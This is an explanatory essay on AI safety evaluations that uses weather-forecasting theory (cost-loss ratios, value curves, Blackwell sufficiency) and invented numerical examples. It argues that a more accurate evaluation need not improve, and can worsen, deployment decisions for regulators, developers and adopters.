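# Reporting AI safety evaluations when better measurement does not mean better decisions

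## Quality, value and the deployment decision

An AI safety evaluation is a test run to inform a decision about an AI system, most often whether to release it and on what terms. More accurate tests should lead to better decisions, and sometimes they do.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. Its release committee has agreed that any model scoring above 20% will be released only with a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. The evaluation team sets the model 50 practice break-ins, and it completes 30. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The team then builds 1,000 tasks, the model completes 600, and the range narrows to between 57% and 63%. The second measurement is much better, but the committee would require the same filter after either test.

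### The test, its readers and their options

Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sort safety evaluations into two groups. Model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs, for example whether a chatbot gives correct answers about virology protocols. Contextual safety evaluations examine what people manage to do with the model. In an uplift study, for instance, testers attempt a task with and without the model, and the evaluator compares the results. Both kinds measure a proxy for the risk. Testing directly whether a chatbot helps with a biological attack would mean carrying one out, so the evaluator measures something related, such as how long planning takes in an invented scenario, and somebody then has to judge how much the result reveals about the real risk.

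The decision-maker is the person or body that relies on an evaluation report to choose an action. Inside a developer it is usually a release committee, though companies differ in who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections are good enough and makes a recommendation, and management decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release, so one model can face several such decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi says that Anthropic's chief executive and board, among others, can veto large advances in capability, but that the company can change the policy whenever it likes.

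A company that adopts the system also makes a decision, but a different one. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) distinguishes whether such a company has enough trustworthy evidence to decide from whether the system is safe. Even with flawless evidence, the company still has to work out its own likely losses.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks they may pose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains that EU law also requires the regulator to keep its demands proportionate, so the regulator has to decide which evaluations to require as well as what to do about the results.

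None of these is an end user, a person who uses the AI system itself. A hospital board that reads an evaluation report before buying a diagnostic assistant is a decision-maker, and the nurse who types questions into the assistant is an end user. The difference matters because the board's choice affects the nurse, who loses any useful answers that a strict filter blocks. Meteorologists, whose work supplies much of the theory here, call decision-makers the "users" of a forecast.

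Broadly, a decision-maker can release the system, release it with safeguards, delay it or withhold it. A company adopting the system has the same options, except that it buys rather than releases. A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a deployed model, such as the filter in the opening example, which engineers would call a classifier. Developers do delay and withhold models. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

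Developers settle part of the decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model must also have them during development. These details may change, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. With any threshold, as in the opening example, once a score is clearly over the line, measuring it more precisely does not change what the threshold requires.

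When the developer releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a document that reports its tests and safety judgments. Regulators, outside critics and companies adopting the model all read the same card, but they have different decisions to make.

### Consistency, quality and value

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, observed that forecasters and the people who rely on them disagree about what makes a forecast good. He attributed this partly to their using "good" for three different things, which he called consistency, quality and value.

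A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own best judgment. If an evaluation lead privately puts the chance that a model would give real help to a novice attacker at 30%, but writes "low risk" in the report because the launch date is close, the report is inconsistent even if the model later proves harmless. Something similar happens in software work. *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, a Communications of the ACM column that applies Murphy's scheme to software projects, reports that project managers have complained of intense pressure to lower their honest estimates, and notes that estimators sometimes lower them before anybody asks.

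Outsiders will struggle to catch this. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) points out that consistency is the only kind of goodness wholly under the forecaster's control, and that other people can hardly verify it because they cannot see the forecaster's judgments. Readers of a system card are in the same position.

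Leaving out doubt is also a failure of consistency. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally does the most damage to quality and value. A team that is unsure but reports only a "pass" is inconsistent in this way. OpenAI did better in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this as a preliminary assessment. OpenAI made its doubt public but did not quantify it.

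In forecasting, quality is how closely the forecast matches what happened. For an AI evaluation, it is how closely the results match what is true of the system, or what the system later does. If a test puts a model's success rate on some class of attack at 60%, and careful trials under realistic conditions also find about 60%, the test has high quality in that respect. But quality has many aspects. In an example from Brooks and Doswell, a forecaster who predicts the yearly average temperature every day has no bias but is still a poor forecaster. Similarly, an AI evaluation could rank ten models correctly by danger while overstating the danger of all ten.

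Value is the benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecast. Suppose a committee plans to release a model without a filter, but adds one after seeing an evaluation result, and the filter prevents attacks. For a committee that counts both harm and cost, the value of that evaluation is the harm avoided minus the cost of the filter. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's point that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions.

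A high-quality evaluation may have little value for a deployment decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to checking forecasts, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but almost never useful. A test confirming that a small translation model cannot design a weapon would be the AI equivalent. A low-quality forecast can also be valuable. In the guide's example, a computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms do arrive, but in different spots. The forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public warning for the region. An evaluation that anticipated the wrong attack technique but the right kind of target might similarly help a security team.

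Mougan and colleagues judge evaluations by their "informational value", meaning how much a test reveals about the risk it is supposed to assess. They look for tests that are realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. Their use of "value" can mislead, because most of what it covers is quality in Murphy's terms. A test could meet all four criteria and still give a particular regulator no reason to act differently.

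### When a precaution pays

An evaluation's value depends on who is deciding and what is at stake for them. The simplest way to reason about this is the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. One of the model's standard examples is ice on the road.

A council has to decide in the afternoon whether to salt a road overnight. Salting costs £1,000, and if ice forms on the unsalted road, accidents will cost £10,000. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, which here is 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 10%. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of ice, leaving the road unsalted would cost £2,000 on average, so the council should salt it. If the chance is 5%, the average loss is only £500, so the council should not salt the road.

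New information changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the decision-maker's threshold. If a better forecasting system raises the estimated chance of ice from 20% to 60%, the council salts the road, as it would have done anyway. A much smaller rise, from 8% to 12%, changes the decision because the council's threshold for salting lies between those figures.

The threshold for acting varies between decision-makers. A council with a quiet road and expensive salt might have a ratio of 50%, so it would be right to do nothing at a 20% chance of ice. For this reason Wilks, a meteorologist at Cornell, regards probabilities as essential for separating the forecaster's job from the decision-maker's. A forecaster who announces only "ice" or "no ice" has chosen a threshold for everyone, as has an evaluator who reports only that a model passed.

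Palmer and Richardson found this effect in real forecasts of rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014, made four and six days ahead. They plotted the forecasts' value against the cost-loss ratio, in a graph known as a value curve. For people with very low or very high ratios, a single best-guess forecast was no better than knowing how often it rains. A set of many forecasts, from which people could work out a probability, had more value at every ratio.

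In a deployment decision, the precaution might be a filter or a three-month delay. The cost would include lost sales and the legitimate requests that end users can no longer make, and the loss would be the harm the precaution prevents. A regulator that counts harm to the whole public may well have a lower ratio of cost to loss than a company that counts mainly its own liability, so the regulator may want the filter at a probability of harm too low for the company to want it.

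The model is crude. Its simple form assumes a single precaution that removes the whole loss, whereas real safeguards let some attacks through. It also needs a number for the loss. Palmer and Richardson accept that the loss may include human suffering and say that one must assume, in principle, that it can have a numerical value. The cost is also hard to estimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an exercise in which a decision-maker writes down the projected cost of declining or delaying a deployment, but concedes that neither the decision-maker nor the project group can accurately check the answer. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the rule will rarely give a release committee a precise cut-off. It is more useful for working out whether a new result could plausibly affect the committee's decision.

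### Two ways in which quality and value come apart

In the opening example, quality rises and the decision stays the same. This can happen outside AI too. Brooks and Doswell checked 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and found that human forecasters were off by an average of 2.80°F, compared with 3.04°F for the best automated method. They left open how much that difference was worth. They thought even a few degrees were unimportant to many people most of the time, but that small improvements can matter a great deal to a traveller when the temperature is near freezing, or to a power company planning its load.

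A case study by Mougan and colleagues suggests how the same thing could happen with a dangerous-capability test. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that gives the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed against real targets, but success is only a weak sign of danger. CyberGym is more realistic and appears to cost more. If a model has clearly failed HonestCyberEval, and a regulator would treat that as grounds to stop testing, also running CyberGym would probably improve the measurement without changing the decision.

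A test may still have been worth running if it did not change the decision. It has to be judged by the results that seemed possible beforehand, so an evaluation that had a fair chance of stopping a release was worthwhile even if the model passed. A test can also be useful for a different decision. *From More to Better* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that can block a launch from those that mainly help developers find and fix a weakness, such as a test of one particular debugging task. It recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decision-making, partly because each added test makes the whole set harder to interpret. Another exercise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* offers one way to check whether a result has such a role. Decision-makers note which claims in a safety case they could remove without changing the decision.

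The other divergence is more troubling, because quality rises while the evaluation becomes less useful to some decision-makers. Missing fog at an airport has such serious consequences that, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains, forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting fog too often and accepting many false alarms. Scores based on squared errors penalise this harshly. If forecasters respond by cutting the false alarms and missing a few more fogs, their score may improve while the airport is worse off. A developer could similarly leave a regulator worse off by tuning a test to raise fewer false alarms about harmless models, if the test then missed more of the dangerous ones. The developer's own release committee might welcome the change, because every false alarm delays a product.

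Murphy knew of such reversals. He noted that the relationship between quality and value is inherently nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality unless one accounts for quality's many aspects. It is harder to tell from theory alone how often this causes trouble in practice. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, thought the interaction too complex for theory to do much more than identify some of its sources. They wanted forecasters to work more closely with the people who rely on forecasts, and to measure what the forecasts were worth to them.

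## Why a more accurate evaluation can leave a decision unchanged or worsen it

A simple invented example can show value falling as accuracy rises, even if the link between them is as complex as Doswell and Brooks thought. The example needs only the cost-loss model and a count of how often each test is right and wrong.

Suppose developers are about to release 1,000 AI models, and 100 of these would each lead to a serious cyberattack. The base rate, b, is the share of cases in which the harm would occur without a precaution, here 0.10. The precaution is a filter that costs £3 million per model and stops the attack completely.

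Two tests could help find the models that need it. Test A flags 60 of the 100 harmful models, a hit rate (H) of 0.60, and 45 of the 900 harmless models, a false alarm rate (F) of 0.05. Test B flags 95 of the harmful models and 270 of the harmless ones, so its H is 0.95 and its F is 0.30. Test A is much more accurate, since it classifies 915 of the 1,000 models correctly (91.5%), compared with 725 (72.5%) for test B.

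### The value formula

Assume for now that a decision-maker adds the filter to every flagged model and no others. Each release then has one of four outcomes. In the table, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents.

| Outcome | Share of all releases | Expense | Test A, per 1,000 | Test B, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (harmful, flagged) | Hb | C | 60 | 95 |
| False alarm (harmless, flagged) | F(1 − b) | C | 45 | 270 |
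| Miss (harmful, not flagged) | (1 − H)b | L | 40 | 5 |
| Correct clearance (harmless, not flagged) | (1 − F)(1 − b) | 0 | 855 | 630 |

Multiplying each share by its expense and adding up gives the average expense per release. Dividing that by L leaves only the cost-loss ratio, r = C/L, in place of the two sums of money:

expense with the test = F(1 − b)r − Hb(1 − r) + b

This figure means little unless compared with what the decision-maker would have spent anyway. *Predictability and economic value* uses two points of comparison. The first is someone who knows only the base rate and so must treat every model alike. Filtering every model costs r on average and filtering none costs b, so a sensible person picks the cheaper option, which costs min(r, b). The second is someone with a perfect test, who would filter only the harmful models, which costs br on average.

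The value of a test, V, is the saving it brings as a share of the saving that a perfect test would bring:

V = [min(r, b) − F(1 − b)r + Hb(1 − r) − b] / [min(r, b) − br]

In the numerator, min(r, b) is the cost of the best blanket policy. F(1 − b)r is the money wasted on false alarms. Hb(1 − r) is the net gain from hits, since each hit avoids a whole loss but still requires paying for the filter. The final b is the cost of never acting, which is the baseline for that gain and waste. The denominator is the most that any test could save.

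If V is 1, the test is as good as a perfect one for this decision-maker. If V is 0, acting on the test is no better than the best blanket policy. If V is below 0, the decision-maker would have done better to ignore the test. A V of 0.40 means the test delivers 40% of the possible saving.

V leaves out the price of the test, which must be subtracted from the saving. *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (Thornes and Stephenson, 2001) suggests that customers could combine a value index like V with measures of quality to choose between forecast providers.

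### Two decision-makers who rank the tests differently

The filter costs £3 million. The developer counts only its own liability of £10 million, so its cost-loss ratio is 3 divided by 10, or 0.30. A regulator might count the harm to the whole public. If it put that harm at £60 million per attack, its ratio would be 3 divided by 60, or 0.05.

| Policy | Regulator's expense per 1,000 releases (£ million) | Developer's expense per 1,000 releases (£ million) |
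|---|---|---|
| Filter every model | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Filter no model | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter what test A flags | 2,715 | 715 |
| Filter what test B flags | 1,395 | 1,145 |
| Filter what a perfect test flags | 300 | 300 |

Without a test, the regulator would want a filter on every model. Test A saves the regulator £285 million out of a possible £2,700 million, so V is about 0.11. Test B saves it £1,605 million, so V is about 0.59. Without a test, the developer would choose to filter no models. Its V is about 0.41 for test A, but following test B would cost it £145 million more than having no test, so its V for test B is about −0.21.

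Suppose an evaluation team replaces test B with test A. Accuracy rises by 19 percentage points, but the regulator's expense almost doubles. The change removes 225 false alarms, which saves £675 million in unnecessary filters. It also adds 35 misses, each costing the regulator £57 million more than a filter, or £1,995 million in total. The developer gains from the same change because a miss costs it only £7 million more than a filter.

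Test A gives 225 fewer false alarms than test B but 35 more misses. These differences balance at a ratio of about 0.135, where the two tests are equally good. Anyone with a lower ratio should prefer test B, and anyone with a higher one should prefer test A.

### Why accuracy picks the wrong test

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. A false alarm wastes C, the price of an unneeded filter. A miss costs L minus C, because the decision-maker loses L when they could have paid C instead. These amounts are equal only if the filter costs half the loss, so choosing a test by its accuracy amounts to assuming that everybody has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5.

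Few of the known examples are close to that. *Predictability and economic value* lists estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Nobody has comparable figures for AI releases, but a severe harm with a cheap safeguard would also give a low ratio.

Accuracy is especially misleading when harm is uncommon. A test that passed all 1,000 models without examining them would be right 90% of the time. It would be far more accurate than test B but useless, because it would never flag a harmful model.

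Doswell and Brooks offered a more extreme counterexample from weather forecasting. They imagined a service that is always wrong, so the weather stays dry when it forecasts rain and turns colder when it forecasts warming. Its accuracy is zero, but an intelligent customer would do very well by preparing for the opposite. In the formula, a test with H = 0 and F = 1 becomes perfect once the reader reverses it, and V rises to 1.

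They admitted that this case was contrived and gave a more ordinary one. Forecasters who measure their accuracy by the share of events they detect can raise their score just by predicting the event more often. As the score rises, the forecasts become less useful to a customer who suffers from false alarms. The developer in the AI example is in the customer's position if its evaluators switch from test A to test B, because the detection rate rises from 60% to 95% while V falls from 0.41 to −0.21.

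Choosing a different score would not solve the problem. In this example, overall accuracy favours test A and the detection rate favours test B, and relying on either score would give some users the worse test for their needs. *Predictability and economic value* explains that V depends on two separate measures of quality, such as H and F, and a single score cannot represent both.

### The value curve

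Plotting V against r gives the value curve. For tests A and B it passes through these points, still assuming that the decision-maker acts on every flag and only on flags:

| Cost-loss ratio | Value of test A | Value of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | −1.75 |

Both curves peak at 0.10, the base rate. At that ratio, filtering every model costs the same as filtering none, so the base rate doesn't help the decision-maker choose between them, and a test can add the most. The height of the peak is H minus F, which is 0.55 for test A and 0.65 for test B. Further from the base rate, one of these two blanket policies becomes hard to beat. At a ratio of 0.01, for example, filtering every model costs so little that even occasional misses outweigh the saving from a test.

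H minus F is a standard measure of forecasting skill, and test B scores higher on it. But it gives only the best value that anybody could get from a test. The developer, whose ratio is well to the right of the peak, could not tell from H minus F that test B is useless to it.

This is a reason to publish the curve. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting system, similarly notes that the Brier score, a common measure of how good probability forecasts are, does not account for the rule people will use to act on them. The paper therefore also shows the forecasts' value over a range of cost-loss ratios.

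### When a result can change the choice

For a test with two possible results, it is easy to work out whose decision it could change.

Test A flags 105 models, of which 60 are harmful, and clears 895, of which 40 are harmful. The probability of harm is therefore 57% for a flagged model and about 4.5% for a cleared one. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds the cost-loss ratio, so someone whose ratio lies between 4.5% and 57% should filter flagged models and leave cleared ones alone. Outside that range, the same action is best after either result, so the test cannot improve the decision.

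In symbols, a test can change the choice when r lies between these limits:

lower limit = (1 − H)b / [(1 − H)b + (1 − F)(1 − b)]

upper limit = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)]

The limits are about 0.045 and 0.57 for test A, and about 0.008 and 0.26 for test B. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives equivalent conditions for acting on a forecast to cost less than both always acting and never acting.

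The two ranges reflect what each test does well. A flag from test A is good evidence for adding a filter, and a clean result from test B is good evidence for leaving one off. Before any test, the odds that a model is harmful are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 12 if it comes from test A, but by only about 3 if it comes from test B. A clean result cuts the odds to about two-fifths of what they were if it comes from test A, and to about a fourteenth if it comes from test B.

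An electricity company wants to use one of these models to help run its network. The filter still costs £3 million, but an attack would cost the company £300 million, so its ratio is 0.01. If test A flags the model, the company should pay for the filter. If test A clears the model, the chance of harm is still 4.5%, more than four times the company's 1% threshold, so it should pay for the filter anyway.

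Suppose the evaluators then improve test A by cutting its false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02. Accuracy rises from 91.5% to 94.2%, but the chance of harm after a clean result falls only from 4.5% to 4.3%, and the company still buys the filter every time.

Fewer false alarms make a flag more convincing, which raises the upper limit of the range from 0.57 to 0.77. That could matter to somebody whose only precaution is very expensive, such as a developer that would have to cancel the product. But the electricity company's choice would change only if the evaluators reduced misses. With the false alarm rate at its original 0.05, test A would need to catch more than about 91% of harmful models before a clean result could justify going without the filter.

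Some improvements, such as catching more harmful models without adding false alarms, cannot make a test less valuable to anyone. The statistician David Blackwell's concept of sufficiency describes such improvements in general. Switching between tests A and B reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so that guarantee does not apply.

Reporting uncertainty can widen the range of ratios at which a forecast has value, as Palmer and Richardson found with rainfall. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, one day ahead, a single forecast had value only at ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while a set of forecasts had value between 0.01 and 0.89.

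### What if the base rate or the error rates are wrong?

All these figures assume a base rate of 10%, but for a new kind of AI harm, perhaps nobody knows the base rate to within a factor of ten. If only 1% of the models were harmful, a model flagged by test A would have an 11% chance of being harmful, and one flagged by test B only about a 3% chance. With its 5% threshold, the regulator should then act on a flag from test A but not on one from test B. Its preference between the tests would reverse even though neither the tests nor its threshold had changed. Two people who disagree about which evaluation is better may therefore be disagreeing about how common the harm is.

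The hit rate is also hard to estimate precisely when evaluators have few confirmed cases of harm. If they had tried test A on only ten harmful models and it had caught six, the true hit rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 31% to 83%. At 83%, a clean result would leave a 2% chance of harm and the regulator could safely skip the filter, but at 31% the chance would be over 7% and the regulator should filter whatever the result. The regulator therefore could not tell whether the test was useful.

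People who use probability forecasts decide how likely an event must be before they act, based on how past forecasts performed. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, also warns that they may get less value from the forecasts than past results suggest if conditions change or the past sample was too small. Both problems seem likely with AI, since each new model may differ from the models evaluators used to check the test.

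Minimising average expense may also be the wrong goal, since Stephenson points out that people often care more about avoiding an enormous total loss. He shows that for extremely rare events, acting on warnings can beat doing nothing on average only if the warnings are much rarer than the events. Judged by average expense alone, the best safety tests would therefore flag almost nothing. A goal of limiting extreme losses can justify more warnings. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and the cost-loss ratio is 0.10. A false alarm rate of 0.08 gave the lowest average loss over 30 days, but a rate of 0.23 best limited extreme losses. A regulator worried mainly about catastrophe could therefore reasonably tolerate more false alarms than is optimal under the value formula.

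### Free and binding use of a result

The negative values in the table arise because the decision-maker always follows the test. When test B flags a model, the chance of harm is 26%, which is below the developer's threshold of 30%. If the developer is free to ignore the test, it should release the model without a filter, as it would have done with no test. The value of test B is then zero, not negative.

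The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. If information is free and decision-makers can respond to it however they choose, they cannot expect to be worse off for having it. The information lets them choose the best action for each possible result instead of a single action for all of them. This cannot be worse on average, because they can still choose the same action every time.

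In the developer's figures, the best choice is to go without filters whatever the result of test B. For the 365 flagged models, filters would cost £1,095 million, while going without them would lead to £950 million of losses. For the 635 cleared models, going without filters is far cheaper, at £50 million. The total is therefore £1,000 million, the same as with no test. With test A, the best choice differs between the two groups, and the total falls to £715 million. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the general condition: the information brings a strict gain unless the same actions are best after every possible result.

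In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering the information must cost nothing and must not alter what is being tested. He illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a crucial match is dry by lighting it, using it up. The decision-maker must also interpret the result correctly and then be able to choose the best action.

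A binding policy removes the freedom to ignore a test result. If the law requires a filter whenever test B flags a model, the developer has to buy filters it considers a waste of money, and V is −0.21. The loss can be much larger when a rule forbids a precaution. Suppose the electricity company's purchasing policy lets it buy a filter only if test A has flagged the model. The company goes without a filter after every clean result, despite the 4.5% chance of a £300 million loss. V is −3.45, so the company would be far better off without the test, filtering every model.

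A policy can also make a good forecast worthless by fixing the action in advance. Doswell and Brooks describe R. J. Leigh's study of airport forecasts for one airline's international flights into Sydney. The airline had to load extra fuel only when the forecast was bad enough. Leigh estimated that the forecasts saved it about 7 million Australian dollars a year, compared with always carrying the fuel. Most other airlines at the time required the extra fuel whatever the forecast, so the forecasts were worth nothing to them for this purpose.

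Even a policy that responds to the evidence can set its threshold for acting too high or too low. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article about a European weather forecasting system, gives an example using temperature forecasts. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, meaning that protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, gets 40% of the possible value from the forecasts by acting whenever the forecast probability reaches 10%, but none by waiting until it passes 50%. A capability threshold that every company must apply, whatever its own costs and losses, carries the same risk.

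There are still reasons to bind a release committee to a test's result. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker will interpret the result properly and act on it, and a committee with a launch date approaching may do neither. If the developer's committee would explain away every flag from test A, leaving it free to do so would cost the developer £285 million compared with a rule that made it obey the flags. With test B, the same committee would save the developer money by ignoring them.

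The regulator has a stronger reason to bind the developer to the test, because the developer doesn't count most of the harm when it chooses freely. If the developer could use test B as it liked, it would filter nothing, and the regulator would count £6,000 million in losses. A rule requiring the developer to follow the test would reduce that to £1,395 million. The regulator could be right to impose the rule even though it has negative value for the developer.

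## When a better evaluation is better for every decision-maker

Some tests would be better for the regulator, the developer and the electricity company. Suppose test C catches 95 of the 100 harmful models, as many as test B, and flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, as few as test A. Its hit rate is 0.95 and its false alarm rate is 0.05. Filtering the models test C flags would cost the regulator £720 million per 1,000 releases and the developer £470 million, less than either would pay with test A or test B. The electricity company can now do without the filter when test C clears a model, because the chance of harm is then about 0.6%, below its 1% threshold.

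### Sufficiency

Everyone can do at least as well with test C because its results contain all the information in the other two tests' results. A reader with only test C could imitate test A by randomly ignoring about 37% of C's flags and randomly flagging about 2% of the models it cleared. To imitate test B, the reader would keep nearly all of C's flags and randomly flag about 26% of the models it cleared. Blackwell called this relation sufficiency. One test is sufficient for another if a reader can reproduce the other's results by adding noise to its own.

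Formally, let s be the true state of the model, here harmful or harmless, and let P(t | s) be the probability that test T gives result t in that state. T is sufficient for another test U if there are probabilities g(u | t), the same in every state, such that

P(u | s) = Σ g(u | t) P(t | s), summing over t, for every result u and every state s.

The probabilities g have to be the same in every state because the person adding the noise knows only the test result, not whether the model is harmful.

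If T is sufficient for U, someone with T can generate an imitation U result and act on it as they would on a real one, with the same average outcome in every state. Their best use of T must therefore be at least as good as any use of U. This holds whatever the costs, losses or base rate, so it applies even to two people who disagree about how common the harm is. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if T is not sufficient for U, some possible decision-maker would do better with U.

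Each of the three tests is a point on a plot of hit rate (vertical axis) against false alarm rate (horizontal axis). A test that flags nothing is at the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything is at the top right. Adding noise to a test's results lets a reader reach any point on the straight lines from the test's point to those two corners. For tests that do better than chance, one yes/no test is sufficient for another if the second test's point lies on or below the first test's lines. The table gives the height of the lines, which is the best hit rate a reader could get at each false alarm rate.

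| False alarm rate | Using test A | Using test B | Using test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The lines for tests A and B cross just past a false alarm rate of 0.20. Each test's point, (0.05, 0.60) for A and (0.30, 0.95) for B, is far above anything a reader could get from the other test, so neither test is sufficient for the other. Test C's line is above both points, so test C is sufficient for both A and B.

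Sufficiency is also relevant to how much of a result to publish. A numerical score is sufficient for a pass or fail grade derived from it, because any reader can apply the cut-off to the score, but nobody can recover the score from the grade.

### What a single accuracy score can settle

Test C classifies 950 of the 1,000 models correctly. So does another test, D, which never raises a false alarm but catches only half the harmful models. But for the regulator, V is 0.84 with test C and −0.06 with test D. Murphy and Ehrendorfer concluded in 1987 that a single accuracy score does not, in general, rank forecasts by value.

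Very accurate forecasts are an exception. Ehrendorfer and colleagues found that relative accuracy, measured for example by mean squared error, usually cannot settle whether one forecasting system is sufficient for another unless the system's accuracy is above a fairly high critical value. For a yes/no test, mean squared error is the share of cases the test gets wrong, so we can calculate the critical values for the invented tests. With a base rate of 10%, any yes/no test that is more than about 95.8% accurate is sufficient for test A. For test B, which is itself only 72.5% accurate, the critical value is about 99.3%. It is that high because test B misses very few harmful models, and when harm is uncommon, a test can miss many more and still have high accuracy.

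With more possible outcomes, more accurate probability forecasts can be worth less to a decision-maker. Murphy's *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) illustrates this with a fruit grower who faces three possible states, involving frosts and freezes, and has three possible actions.

A more accurate forecast can lead to a more expensive decision, as this invented example shows. A grower can do nothing, run fans for £2,000 or light heaters for £6,000. Without protection, a frost costs £10,000 and a freeze £30,000. Fans prevent only the frost damage, while heaters prevent both. The morning forecast gives a 45% chance of no frost, 45% of frost and 10% of a freeze, so fans are the cheapest choice on average. The evening forecast changes these to 25%, 55% and 20%, and heaters become the cheapest on average because a freeze is more likely. That night there is a frost.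 The evening forecast was more accurate, because it gave the frost a higher probability and had a smaller squared error, but it led the grower to spend £6,000 on heaters when £2,000 on fans would have prevented the same damage.

This could not happen on a single night with only two possible outcomes, because a higher probability for the true outcome always means a lower one for the other. It can happen over many nights, even with two outcomes, as tests A and B show. A release committee that can release a model, filter it or withhold it is in much the same position as the grower.

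The more detailed a test's results, the less a single score can capture. Two numbers, H and F, are enough to describe a yes/no test, but describing a test that sorts models into ten risk grades takes 18, nine for harmful models and nine for harmless ones. The meteorologists' online guide, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, lists nine attributes of forecast quality that Murphy described, including bias (whether forecasts are too high or too low on average) and association (whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together).

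Which of these attributes matters depends on the decision. The owner of a large battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, so they need to know which hours will be cheapest. A forecast that put every price £20 too high would have large errors but would lead the owner to choose the same hours as an accurate forecast would. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (2025) examines this decision using 192 price forecasts and seven statistical measures, and argues that the usual error scores do not adequately reflect what forecasts are worth.

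The best single figure to publish depends on the reader. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, consider people who must decide how much protection to buy as well as whether to buy it. The right amount is the level that the outcome will exceed with a probability equal to the person's cost-loss ratio. If a security team with a ratio of 0.10 is deciding how many attacks a day to prepare for, it should choose the number that attacks will exceed on one day in ten. A team with a ratio of 0.50 should prepare for the median, so an evaluator who publishes only the median leaves the first team without the number it needs.

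### Scoring rules as averages over decision-makers

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0.

The Brier score can also be read as an average over decision-makers. Suppose their cost-loss ratios r are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all of them are told that a model has probability p of being harmful. Those with ratios below p add the filter. If the model is harmless, each of them has wasted r, measured in units of the loss, and adding up the waste from 0 to p gives p²/2. If the model is harmful, each decision-maker with a ratio above p has lost 1 − r more than necessary by going without the filter,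 which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. The Brier score is exactly double these totals, p² for a harmless model and (1 − p)² for a harmful one.

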